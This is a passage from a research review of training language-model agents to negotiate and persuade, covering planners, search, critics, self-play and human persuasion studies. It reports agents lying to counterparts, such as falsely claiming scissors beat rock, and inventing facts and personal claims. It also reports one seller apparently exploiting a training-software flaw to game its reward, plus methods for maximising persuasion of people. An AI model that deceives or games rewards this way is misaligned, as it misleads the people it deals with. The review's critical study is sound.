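After reinforcement learning, three sentences made up 82% of the word-by-word agent's messages. The modular agent's messages remained readable, but it held to its price just as firmly. Both agents had practised against a frozen imitation model that gave in after a few rounds of insistence, but people often refused to give in.

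The training reward for a failed negotiation was −1. Reinforcement learning lowered the modular agent's score with people from about −0.11 to −0.56, if we score failed conversations the same way and assume the utilities are averages over completed deals. Having a separate manager kept the agent's language from getting worse, but not its strategy. The agent that simply split the difference when making counter-offers scored best, at −0.08.

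### Twenty-seven strategies and four experts

Zeng et al. use a similar division of labour to ask for donations. A small network chooses among 27 persuasion strategies, such as praising the donor or appealing to the charity's credibility. It estimates the total reward from each strategy, including rewards in later turns, so it can choose one that takes time to work. The system then looks for a suitable sentence in PersuasionForGood, a collection of 1,017 conversations in which one online worker asks another to give some of their pay to the charity Save the Children. If it finds none, a language model writes the reply.

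The network also receives an estimate of the persuadee's personality. The people in PersuasionForGood answered surveys about their personality, values and background, which gave 25 numerical measures and seven categorical traits. Each categorical trait takes eight numbers, so the full profile has 25 + 7 × 8 = 81 numbers. Another network predicts this profile from the latest exchange and updates it every turn.

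Versions of the agent with the profile generally earned more reward over 240 test conversations, but this reward is a weak measure of persuasion. It comes from three small models that predict agreement, donations and changes of mind from the dialogue. They explain only about 1% of the variation in agreement, 16% in donations and 6% in changes of mind, and the agreement model does no better than chance. The profile may have helped the agent raise these models' predictions without making it more persuasive.

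The simulated persuadee is also unreliable, and no person talked to the trained agent. In the paper's sample dialogue, the persuader asks how much the persuadee would like to give. The persuadee replies as if it were the fundraiser, asking whether $2 would "feel comfortable for you today" and explaining how many children that amount could feed.

Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PersuaRL*, train a selector to decide which information a sales agent should have before it replies to a customer looking for motor insurance. Four expert models can supply a persuasion strategy, the customer's intent, the important insurance terms and the customer's mood. The selector can switch each expert on or off, which gives 16 combinations. Training alternates between two steps:

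1. The selector samples eight combinations for the same point in a conversation. A generator writes a reply with each, and GRPO reinforces the selections whose replies score best. The score covers strategy, intent, relevance and repetition, and includes a rating from a judge model.
2. The generator learns to write the recorded reply when given the best combination of expert advice.

Human raters gave a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model 3.10 out of 5 for persuasive effectiveness after ordinary imitation training, and 4.54 with PersuaRL. Scores from a judge model rose less, from 3.65 to 4.12. The same judge gave 4.25 to a 70-billion-parameter model with no training for this task. The human raters read individual replies and were not customers.

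PersuaRL chooses a strategy but does not plan ahead. During training, the next turn always comes from the recorded conversation, whatever the agent has just written, so the agent gets no credit for asking a question that would have drawn out a useful answer two turns later. Kirti and colleagues therefore describe each choice of strategy as a "single-step decision problem".

### Searching through imagined conversations

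An agent can plan without any training by simulating how the conversation might go. Lewis and colleagues simulated continuations of ten candidate messages. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) adapts the tree search used in game-playing programs. Its system, GDP-Zero, uses ChatGPT to play the persuader and the donor, suggest strategies and judge how well the conversation is going.

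Each simulation starts from the current conversation and follows a path through a tree of strategies, such as an emotional appeal followed by a request. At each branch, the program takes the strategy a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to a)

where Q(a) is the average result of a so far and c controls how much the program explores. For example, suppose c is 1 and the program has run nine simulations. It tried an emotional appeal six times, with an average result of 0.4, and a logical appeal three times, with an average of 0.3. The values are 0.4 + 3/7 = 0.83 and 0.3 + 3/4 = 1.05, so it tries the logical appeal next, even though the emotional one has done better.

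When the search reaches a strategy it has not yet explored beyond, ChatGPT suggests what might come next. To evaluate the conversation at that point, the program adds a request for a donation and has ChatGPT write the donor's reply ten times. A refusal counts as −1 and a donation as +1, with milder reactions in between. The program then uses the average score to update Q for every strategy on the path. After all the simulations, the agent uses the strategy that the search visited most often.

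The tree stores sequences of strategies, not fixed sentences, and ChatGPT writes up to three versions of the dialogue at each point. With only one version, an unlikely reply from the simulated donor could distort everything that follows. But if ChatGPT's simulated donors respond to different appeals than real donors do, more simulations will only strengthen the agent's preference for a bad plan.

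With five simulations, a ChatGPT judge preferred GDP-Zero's replies to ordinary ChatGPT replies 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. With 50 simulations, it preferred them 59% of the time, but each reply took more than 12 minutes. In live tests with crowdworkers, the researchers used ten simulations, which took about 35 seconds. People rated GDP-Zero as more convincing than ChatGPT (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). The estimated probability of a donation was 0.79 against 0.73, a difference that the paper does not mark as statistically significant.

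### Planning moves in Diplomacy

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's CICERO, the most successful early combination of planning and conversation. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory. They negotiate privately in pairs, make promises they don't have to keep, and then all move at once.

Before each message, CICERO predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations it has had. It then chooses its own move and a move it will try to get the message's recipient to make. These two moves form an intent, and a language model writes a message to match. Filters then remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would reveal too much to an opponent.

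The predictions combine what people usually do with what would benefit them. An imitation model, trained on human games, gives each move a probability τ(a), and a second model estimates the move's value, Q(a). The planner repeatedly updates its predictions using the rule

probability of a ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) ÷ λ)

Suppose the imitation model predicts an 80% chance that an ally will keep a promise, but the ally would score one point more by breaking it. The rule then predicts a 23% chance of betrayal if λ is 5 and a 65% chance if λ is 0.5. A larger λ keeps the prediction closer to human habit, while a smaller λ gives more weight to the players' own advantage.

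The value model learned from games the program played against itself, but the same rule kept it close to human play. This guarded against the kind of drift that Lewis and colleagues saw when both of their agents kept learning.

CICERO played 40 online games against 82 people who had not been told that a particular opponent was a program. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Experts judged 93% of sample messages consistent with the plan when the language model received intents, and 83% when it did not.

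The result shows that a planner can guide free conversation with people, but CICERO planned its moves further ahead than its messages. It estimated how a move would affect later board positions but did not model how a message would affect its relationship with a player over the rest of the game. Intents consisted only of moves, so the planner could not use them to make the language model ask a question or reveal information for strategic reasons.

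### Replacing search with a critic

Search is slow because it has to imagine new conversations before every reply. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, do most of this work in advance by training a critic on recorded conversations. The critic advises GPT-4, whose own weights do not change. Training the critic takes three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 holds 2,500 conversations with simulated donors, who can give up to $2. The persuader has only a simple prompt and raises an average of $0.21.
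2. A language model summarizes each conversation at every turn. Another model converts the summaries, and the strategy the persuader chose at that point, into lists of numbers.
3. A small neural network learns Q(s, a, g), the likelihood that conversation s will reach a future g if the persuader uses strategy a. The futures are later points in the same recorded conversations.

The critic learns from a chain of predictions, as ArCHer's does, with a reward of 1 if the conversation has reached the chosen future and 0 otherwise. It learns V(s, g) alongside Q. V(s, g) is the likelihood of reaching that future when the persuader chooses well. Training penalizes estimates of V that are too low four times as heavily as those that are too high, so that V reflects the better strategies in the records rather than the average.

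During a conversation, GPT-4 proposes a strategy and a language model describes two good futures and two bad ones. The critic estimates the likelihood of each. GPT-4 then reads these predictions, explains what might go wrong and revises its strategy before writing the message. In one example, GPT-4's first strategy was to tell a sceptical donor about the charity's achievements. The critic gave a 0.11 chance that this would interest the donor and a 0.58 chance that the donor would remain unconvinced. GPT-4's revised strategy was to offer financial reports and independent endorsements instead.

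Suppose a donor says, "I gave to a charity once and never found out where the money went." The agent could tell the story of a child the charity helped, or it could first ask what information the donor would have wanted.

| Possible future | Tell a story | Ask about the missing information |
|---|---|---|
| The donor asks how to give | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| The donor wants to see how the charity spends its money | 0.20 | 0.62 |
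| The donor repeats the same doubt | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| The donor ends the conversation | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The figures do not add up to one because more than one of these outcomes can occur in the same conversation. The story might get a warmer immediate reply, since few people respond rudely to a child's misfortune, but the critic predicts that the donor's doubt will return. The agent therefore writes, "What would you have liked them to tell you?" If the donor asks for a breakdown of spending, the agent can provide one on the next turn and then ask for a donation. The question raises no money itself, but it makes the later request more likely to succeed.

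Hong, Dragan and Levine also tested the method on a simulated shopping site and on Avalon, a game of hidden roles. In Avalon, the agent plays Merlin, who knows which players are evil but has to help the good side without revealing that he knows. The table shows the average over 100 test runs for each task.

| Agent | Donation | Successful purchases | Avalon games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning before it acts | $0.54 | 27% | 21% |
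| GPT-4 with general tree search, 5 simulations | $0.52 | 28% | 22% |
| GPT-4 with general tree search, 30 simulations | $0.78 | 44% | 38% |
| Best search designed for the task | $0.74 | 48% | 42% |
| GPT-2 trained with ArCHer | $0.36 | 32% | 19% |
| GPT-4 with the critic | $0.87 | 48% | 47% |

The critic's clearest advantage is speed. The agent using it took 5 seconds per decision when shopping and 6 in Avalon, while the specialized searches took 46 and 62. In Avalon, it won only five more games in 100 than the best search, a difference that could easily be chance.

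The descriptions of possible futures seem to matter. When the critic gave GPT-4 only a single probability of success, the average donation was $0.53, about the same as with no critic. When GPT-4 picked the best of five strategies instead of revising one, it raised $0.61. GPT-3.5, instructed to be sceptical, played the donors in all these tests, so the results do not show that the critic can predict how people will respond.

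### When the records contain no good strategy

In offline learning, an agent learns from recorded conversations, so it doesn't need a live counterpart. None of the recorded conversations has to be perfect. If one persuader opened well and another recovered well from a refusal, a critic can learn to value both moves, and the agent can combine them.

But if every persuader in the records gave up after the first refusal, the critic has no evidence of what happens when a persuader continues. Its estimates for untried replies can be far too high. Suppose ten such replies are each worth 0.3, and the critic's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.45 on average, and an agent that picks the highest will often be choosing the largest error. An agent that practises live would try the reply and discover the mistake. Offline methods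 instead lower their estimates for replies unlike those in the records. This prevents the worst errors, but it also keeps the agent from discovering a strategy that the records lack.

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, fill the gap by rewriting old conversations. It is easier to see what a persuader should have said after reading how the donor reacted. Starting from PersuasionForGood, they take four steps:

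1. GPT-3.5 reads a whole conversation, finds three places where the persuader could have done better, and writes a replacement for each. The software picks one at random.
2. Another model continues the conversation from the new message to the end.
3. A language model estimates the donation, using real conversations and their results as examples.
4. The new conversations join the originals, making the dataset five times as large, and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model learns from all of them by offline reinforcement learning.

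The model in the second step first trains on the human conversations, because ordinary chat models simulate donors who are too agreeable. Some continuations come from a version trained only on the quarter of conversations that raised the least money, so the agent also learns to deal with difficult donors.

The table shows the average donation, out of a maximum of $2.

| Agent | Simulated donors | People |
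|---|---|---|
| Imitates the best human conversations | $0.42 | $0.31 |
| Imitates the best conversations after rewriting | $0.51 | $0.35 |
| Reinforcement learning on conversations written from scratch | $0.64 | $0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning with rewritten conversations | $0.85 | $0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 choosing from a list of strategies | $0.40 | $0.51 |
| GDP-Zero | $0.35 | $0.42 |

With simulated donors, the rewritten conversations and reinforcement learning both helped. The best agent raised $0.21 more than one that learned from entirely new synthetic conversations, and $0.34 more than one that only imitated the best conversations after rewriting. With people, it raised only $0.05 more than the next best agent. Just 15 people took part, and donations to the best agent had a standard deviation of $0.75, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The paper's claim that the method "greatly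 outperforms" earlier agents with real people is too strong, at least for donations.

Rewriting adds strategies to the records without showing that they work. Nobody observed how the original donor would have reacted to the new message, so the agent learns from a model's guess. Rewriting can also add falsehoods. One suggested rewrite mentions a Syrian boy named Ahmad who can now go to school thanks to donors, and GPT-3.5 appears to have made him up. In another example, a donor mentions having children, and the trained agent answers, "I have children of my own". Neither the reward nor the rewriting instructions penalize such statements.

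### Modules or one trained model?

A separate planner lets developers see which strategy it chose and forbid some strategies. It has far fewer options to learn about than a model that can write any sentence, so it may need less data. The critic that advises GPT-4 also works with other models whose weights are private.

The drawback is that the designer decides in advance what counts as a move. An agent given 27 strategies cannot invent another, and CICERO could not plan to ask a question. Errors also pass from one part to the next. Zeng et al.'s strategy-labelling model is right about 68% of the time, and a good strategy helps little if the generator words it badly. A model trained as a whole can adjust its strategy and wording together, but it needs a counterpart to train with, and any weakness in that counterpart can affect everything it learns.

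None of the studies reviewed here compares the two approaches on equal terms. Hong, Dragan and Levine ran the ArCHer baseline on GPT-2 but used the critic to advise GPT-4, a far stronger model. GPT-4 raised $0.54 without a critic, compared with $0.36 for ArCHer, so the choice of model could account for much of the difference. Kirti and colleagues do not test a model trained as a whole by reinforcement learning.

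He et al. come closest to a fair comparison, since they trained both of their agents on the same tasks with the same rewards. But the modular agent borrowed its sentences from people, which made it easier for that agent to seem human. They also trained the word-by-word agent without the regular imitation updates that Lewis et al. used to protect the language in *Deal or No Deal*. Today's language models start with much better English, so protecting it is a weaker reason to separate strategy from wording than it was in 2018.

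A fair test of whether a separate planner helps would give two copies of the same language model the same reward, practice counterpart and computing budget. One copy would learn to write whole messages, while the other would learn only to choose strategies, which a frozen copy would put into words. Both should then face new counterparts, including people, with the same time to reply. Price haggling is probably the least promising task for this test, because the buyer trained without a separate planner already won most of the surplus. Negotiations with several terms, or persuasion that depends on finding a hidden objection, would be better.

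## Does the skill carry over to unfamiliar opponents?

An agent learns to negotiate against the counterpart it practises with. If the bicycle buyer always trains with a seller who gives in at the fourth refusal, it will learn to refuse four times and will lose deals with less patient sellers. The buyer trained for its share of the surplus still did better than GPT-5.4 when both faced an unfamiliar seller, but it lost a quarter of the deals it could have made. Other experiments change the practice partner, the test partner or the task, which helps to separate general negotiating skill from knowledge of one opponent.

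### What a practice partner can teach

Training against a frozen counterpart saves compute and is stable, but the counterpart's mistakes never change, so the learner has all of training to find them. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The two models divided coins that were worth more to whichever held the winning rock-paper-scissors hand. After about 50 updates, the small model began to outscore the larger one. In some conversations it falsely claimed that scissors beat rock and asked for most of the coins, and the larger model agreed, which a counterpart that applied the rules correctly would not do.

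Training against a pool of opponents makes such tricks less rewarding, because each one works on only part of the pool. Bergemann and colleagues, who trained against GPT-4.1 alone, suggest using a population of models or earlier versions of the learner.

In self-play, the model trains against a copy of itself that is also learning. The copy may soon lose any weakness the model exploits, which keeps the practice challenging. But the best reply to the current copy may work poorly against the next one, and the two copies can develop habits that other opponents don't share, as when the models' language drifted in the 2017 experiments.

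### Sellers of four sizes

Tabacof and Joglekar used a small pool. They trained four sizes of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms. The practice buyer was GPT-5.4-mini in 80% of negotiations and GPT-5.5 in the rest. The reward was

reward = value of the contract to the seller (0 to 1), or −0.3 if there is no deal, minus small penalties

The penalties subtract up to 0.05 for unreadable messages and up to 0.05 for talks that run past round nine of the twelve allowed. Even the worst contract is worth 0, so the seller always does better by signing one. The experiment therefore tests how good a contract the seller can get, but not whether it can tell when to walk away.

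The researchers tested every version of the seller on the same 1,152 negotiations. They drew 64 sets of private priorities for each of nine kinds of deal and ran each set with two new buyers, GPT-5.6-Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives average scores, counting each failed negotiation as −0.3. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights.

| Size | Untrained | Standard rate, 104 updates | Gain | Triple rate, 56 updates | Gain |
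|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | +0.001 | 0.460 | +0.037 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | +0.023 | 0.518 | +0.089 |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | +0.063 | 0.601 | +0.076 |
| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | +0.078 | 0.623 | +0.080 |

Which model sizes benefit from training depends partly on tuning. At the standard rate, training seems to help large models but not the smallest. The 2.3B seller's average contract value rose from 0.469 to 0.496, but the share of deals it closed fell from 94% to 91%, and the two effects cancelled out. At the triple rate, all four sizes improved, and the 4.5B model gained the most. For the two larger models, a long run at the standard rate did about as well as a shorter one at the triple rate.

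The design can't isolate the effect of size because the two smaller models have a different architecture from the two larger ones, and the larger models used far more computing power for the same number of updates. About half of the rise in gains at the standard rate falls between 4.5B and 12B, where the architecture changes. Starting ability mattered a good deal, since the untrained 12B model outscored both smaller models even after they were trained. That untrained model also did as well as Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504) when they took the seller's role.

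The main change in the larger sellers after training was that they stated their terms first. The untrained 12B model named a contract term in its opening message in 2% of negotiations, and the version trained at the triple rate did so in 77%. For the 31B model, the figure rose from 26% to almost 100%. Those openings asked for contracts worth about 0.75 to the seller, and the final deals were worth about 0.13 less. This looks like anchoring, but the 4.5B seller gained the most and opened this way only 21% of the time.

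At the standard rate, around 90% of the 12B and 31B sellers' gain came out of the buyer's share. At the triple rate, only about half did, and the contracts were worth more to the two parties combined. The reward depends only on the seller's side, so this increase in combined value was a by-product of training.

### A gain against one buyer

Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the 2.3B model at ten times the standard rate. Its average score rose by 0.050, more than at the triple rate, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the higher rate. But the score rose by 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, which comes from the same family as both practice buyers, and fell by 0.012 against Claude Sonnet 5, a difference too small to distinguish from no change.

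This seller had become stubborn during training. The average value of its contracts rose from 0.469 to 0.582, but its deal rate fell from 94% to 88%. In the negotiations that failed, it typically repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns. Its messages also contained 131 unfilled placeholders, such as "specializing in [mention your specialty]".

The seller trained at ten times the standard rate may also have found a flaw in the training software. During training, a seller could attach new terms to its acceptance, and the software closed the deal on those terms even if the buyer had never offered them. The test software ignored such additions. This seller attached terms to 56% of the acceptances that closed its deals, compared with at most 5% for the untrained sellers.

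With only one test buyer from each family, we can't tell whether the seller adapted to OpenAI's models in general or just did well against this one. But the result shows that a pool can be too narrow to protect against overfitting, since two buyers from one company may share the same weaknesses.

The experiment had only one training run per setting. The published margins of error, such as 0.064 to 0.092 for the 31B model's gain at the standard rate, cover chance variation in the choice of test scenarios but not variation between training runs. A second run might have produced a noticeably different seller. When Piche and colleagues repeated one of their methods eight times, two runs ended in the opposite behaviour from the other six.

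### New goods and new games

The ninth kind of deal, a used-car sale, never appeared in training. At the standard rate, the gains there were +0.006, −0.003, +0.032 and +0.008 from the smallest model to the largest. At the triple rate, they were +0.059, +0.042, +0.020 and +0.006. With 128 negotiations per seller, the margin of error is about 0.03, as large as most of these effects. Tabacof and Joglekar had planned to double the number of car negotiations if the largest model's result was unclear, but didn't because of the cost. The results therefore don't show whether the skill transfers to car sales. Discouragingly, the 31B seller trained at the triple rate began 78% of its car negotiations by speaking as if it were the buyer.

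Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, tested whether training on one task helps on others. They trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each of six tasks, with a reward only at the end, and tested every copy on all six. The table shows some of the scores, which range from 0 to 1. Craigslist and Marketplace both involve haggling over a price, the job offer task involves negotiating five terms, and in the calendar task an assistant has to get its user a convenient meeting time.

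| Trained on | Craigslist | Marketplace | Job offer | Deal or No Deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Craigslist | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Marketplace | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Job offer | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Calendar | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

Learning to haggle in one market helped a great deal in the other. It did not help with job offers, where the Marketplace agent did worse than the untrained model. Training on job offers brought small gains in other games with several terms. Training on calendar scheduling nearly halved the score on Craigslist, perhaps because an agent that has learned to find a mutually free slot gives way too easily on price, though the paper doesn't test this. The two haggling agents were also trained to imitate examples before reinforcement learning, so some of the skill they carried over may have come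 from that stage.

A model can learn all six tasks in sequence, but the order matters. Hua and colleagues put the calendar task first, where later training could repair the damage, and the job-offer task last, because the model easily lost that skill. The final model averaged 0.627, compared with 0.584 for a random order and 0.562 for a deliberately bad one. Without special training, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.619 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.708.

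### One seller and several buyers

A seller with several interested buyers also has to work out which of them can pay the most. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a Qwen3-30B model to do this against frozen copies of the price-haggling buyer described earlier. Three buyers want the same product, and none can see the others' conversations. The seller can send at most seven messages in total and three to any one buyer. The buyers' budgets are 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% of the list price. All three open at 25–30% of the list price, so the seller can tell almost nothing about their budgets from the first offers.

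The reward for a sale is (price − cost) ÷ (list price − cost), capped at 1. No sale earns 0, and an offer below cost or a formatting error earns −1. One test product was a stroller caddy with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. The untrained model spoke to one buyer and sold at $19.00, for a reward of 0.015. The trained model quoted the full list price to all three buyers in turn. One raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the model accepted for a reward of 0.847.

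The seller learned in stages over 72 updates. It first stopped selling below cost, then closed more deals at poor prices with whichever buyer was closest to agreeing. It started to raise its prices and pick out the richest buyer only after about update 30, and these two skills improved together.

Liu and colleagues then changed the market to one with five buyers, whose budgets were between 40% and 115% of the list price. The buyers could open however they liked, and the seller had nine messages. The last column for each market shows how often a completed sale went to the buyer with the largest budget.

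| Seller | Original market: reward | Deal rate | Richest buyer | New market: reward | Deal rate | Richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.580 | 83% | 99.5% | 0.540 | 71% | 71% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.123 | 68% | 38% | 0.400 | 95% | 47% |
| Untrained | −0.151 | 36% | 57% | 0.059 | 74% | 56% |

The trained seller stayed ahead, but its lead over GPT-5.1 shrank from 0.457 to 0.140, partly because the richest buyer was easier to identify in the new market. The richest buyer made the highest opening offer 64% of the time, and GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning sold to the richest buyer in 69% of its deals while talking to barely more than one buyer per product.

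The paper describes the trained seller's lower deal rate as "strategic selectivity". It could also be left over from training, where one buyer could always afford the list price and holding out for a price close to it made sense. In the new market, each buyer has an 80% chance of a budget below the list price, so in about 33% of markets (0.8⁵) none of the five buyers can afford it. Deals were still possible, since one of the untrained models had a 96% deal rate. Comparing the trained seller's deal rate in markets with and without a buyer who can afford the list price would show which explanation is right, but the main results don't separate the two cases.

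The new buyers were also not entirely unfamiliar, because they came from three checkpoints of one training run and the seller had practised with the middle one. The test therefore shows that the seller can cope with a different market structure, but it gives little evidence of how the seller would do against another company's model, let alone a person.

### Practising against a copy

In a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, self-play provably leads, under certain conditions, to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Most negotiations aren't like this, since both sides lose if they fail to agree. Many conventions can then work between two copies of the same model, and nothing ensures that other opponents use the same one.

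Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested this with the game from *Deal or No Deal*. If a player earns X points and its partner earns Y, the player's reward is

reward = X + λY

With λ = 0, each player's score depends only on its own points, as in the original. With λ = 1, the players share one total, and with λ = −1, each gains what the other loses. Two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games, then the researchers fine-tuned the model on the conversations that scored above average and repeated the cycle up to ten times. This method is related to the policy-gradient methods above but is simpler, and it reinforces good games without penalizing bad ones.

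| Reward | With a copy, before and after | With people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Own points only | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Shared total | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

The gains from self-play carried over to games with people, which was largely not true of the 2017 agents. They came almost entirely from completing more deals. In the original game, the deal rate with people rose from 13% to 77%, while the points per completed deal (the score divided by the deal rate) stayed at roughly 6. The untrained GPT-3.5 kept inventing items and submitting impossible divisions, and self-play stopped this. More than a quarter of the trained model's games with people still ended in a division that could have been better for one player without being worse for the other. When the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 human games, it scored 4.8 with people, and two rounds of self-play raised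 this only to 5.7.

With λ = −1, the copies developed a private convention of entering what the other player should take instead of their own share. Suppose two copies agree to split three books, with the first getting two and the second getting one. The first enters 1 and the second enters 2, which adds up to three, so the deal counts. But if a person agrees to take one book, the person and the model both enter 1. The total is only two, so both score zero. About 95% of preliminary games with people ended without a deal, even though the model's deal rate against itself had been rising all along.

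### When does cooperation survive?

The coin game that Piche and colleagues used shows how self-play affects cooperation. In each round, two players each send one message and then ask for some of ten coins. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. Both players see each other's hands and requests before the next round.

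If both players always ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to the winning hand, one earns 100 and the other earns nothing, which averages 50 as the hands change from round to round. Honesty earns more over time, but in any single round the player with the losing hand does better by asking for everything.

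The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by ordinary self-play, rewarding each copy for its own coins. All of them became greedy, in this game and in two others. Rewarding both players for their combined earnings fixes this between two agents trained the same way, but leaves them defenceless against a greedy one. The last column of the table gives the agent's earnings first.

| Training | With a copy of itself | With a greedy agent |
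|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | 27.5 | 27.5 v 27.5 |
| Combined earnings | 49.9 | 17.5 v 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 v 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment, in the last row, takes into account that the other player is learning too. It changes how strongly training reinforces each action. Leaving out the discounts:

weight = own advantage now + β × (sum of own past advantages) × other player's advantage now

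Suppose β is 1 and a generous offer would lower the agent's payoff by 1 and raise the other player's by 3. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, the weight is −1 + 2 × 3 = +5, so training encourages the offer. If they add up to −2, the weight is −1 − 2 × 3 = −7, so training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous when it has done well so far and to hold back after being cheated. A new learner trained against a frozen agent of this kind could not exploit it and learned to cooperate.

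Two of the eight runs turned greedy anyway, and a model from another family, Olmo 3, produced gibberish after about 400 updates. In one of the three games, cooperation collapsed unless the agent practised against earlier versions of itself. But this practice did not prevent greed by itself, and every run became greedy without the extra term in the formula.

Cooperation lasts in these experiments because the players meet again and each can see what the other did. When someone sells a bicycle to a stranger, neither can punish a lie in a later round, so there is little reason to expect the same cooperation. Training also requires information about how well the other player is doing, which is easy to get in a simulation but usually impossible to get for a rival company's agent.

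### Against people

People are not necessarily tougher opponents than models. In *PieArena* (2026), Zhu, Cui and colleagues had students at the end of an MBA negotiation course bargain with GPT-5, which had instructions but no training for the task. In a property sale where price was the only issue, GPT-5 won 60.3% of the surplus across 68 completed deals. In a job negotiation with seven terms, the students won 53.8% across 40 deals, a lead small enough to be chance. The students had just had coaching on this type of negotiation, while GPT-5 had extra software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round.

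In the property sale, the students always sold and GPT-5 always bought. Zhu and colleagues report no property sales between two students, so we don't know how much of the 60.3% comes from the buyer having the easier role. The students switched roles in the job negotiation, which makes it the fairer comparison.

The researchers also measured how much value pairs of negotiators create together, using another job offer negotiation. Pairs of students reached 87% of the maximum on average, pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96%, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents reached only 80%. With the planning software, the Claude Opus 4.5 pairs rose to 90% and the GPT-5 pairs barely changed. So the ability to find good trades varies a lot between models, and a weaker model can gain much of it without changes to its weights.

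An agent trained against simulations might not do as well as GPT-5, because it could learn the quirks of its practice partner, and GPT-5 had no such partner. Simulated people also differ from real ones in ways that matter for bargaining. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail service tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customers. On an index of how closely a group resembles human customers, separate groups of people scored 92.7 and the best model scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative and volunteered all their details at once. When the service agent made a mistake, they tried something else where people would have complained. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. More capable models were not reliably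 better at imitating customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) similarly found that simulated users were more polite than people and asked more questions.

A customer and a service agent mostly want the same thing, so these figures don't measure how far a simulated *opponent* differs from a person. The participants were also acting out someone else's problem, which probably made them calmer than real customers. Still, a lack of irritation is a serious flaw in a negotiator's practice partner. A simulator that stays polite through the tenth refusal could teach an agent to keep repeating its demands, as the imitation model taught one to do in 2017. Of the trained agents in this section, only the GPT-3.5 players have bargained with people.

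## How much do trained persuaders move real people?

Most of the persuaders described so far have talked only to other language models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a far larger experiment on people, which *Science* later published. They had 76,977 UK adults each discuss politics with one of 19 models. The models argued for positions on 707 issues, balanced between left and right.

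Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model for 2 to 10 turns and then rated it again. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between this treatment group and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the treatment group averages 58 and the control group 49, the effect is 9 percentage points, whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot.

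The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Choosing the best of twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive, neither of which was reinforcement learning. The first was imitation, in which they fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study.

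The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a participant's opinion would change. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuader drafted 12 replies (20 in the third study), and the software sent the one with the highest predicted change.

Choosing replies this way doesn't change the persuader's weights. Reinforcement learning would train the persuader to write high-scoring replies itself, as IterPO does with its critic's scores. Selection is simpler and works with models whose weights are private, but it needs a dozen drafts for every message and can't produce a reply that the persuader would never draft.

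The benefit depends on how much the drafts differ. If their predicted effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. Going from 12 drafts to 20 therefore helps less than using a model that writes more varied drafts. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Models | Method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 405B | Imitation | +0.26 |
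| Llama 3.1, 8B and 405B | Reward model | +2.32 |
| Commercial models, second study | Reward model | −0.08 |
| Commercial models, third study | Reward model | +0.80 |

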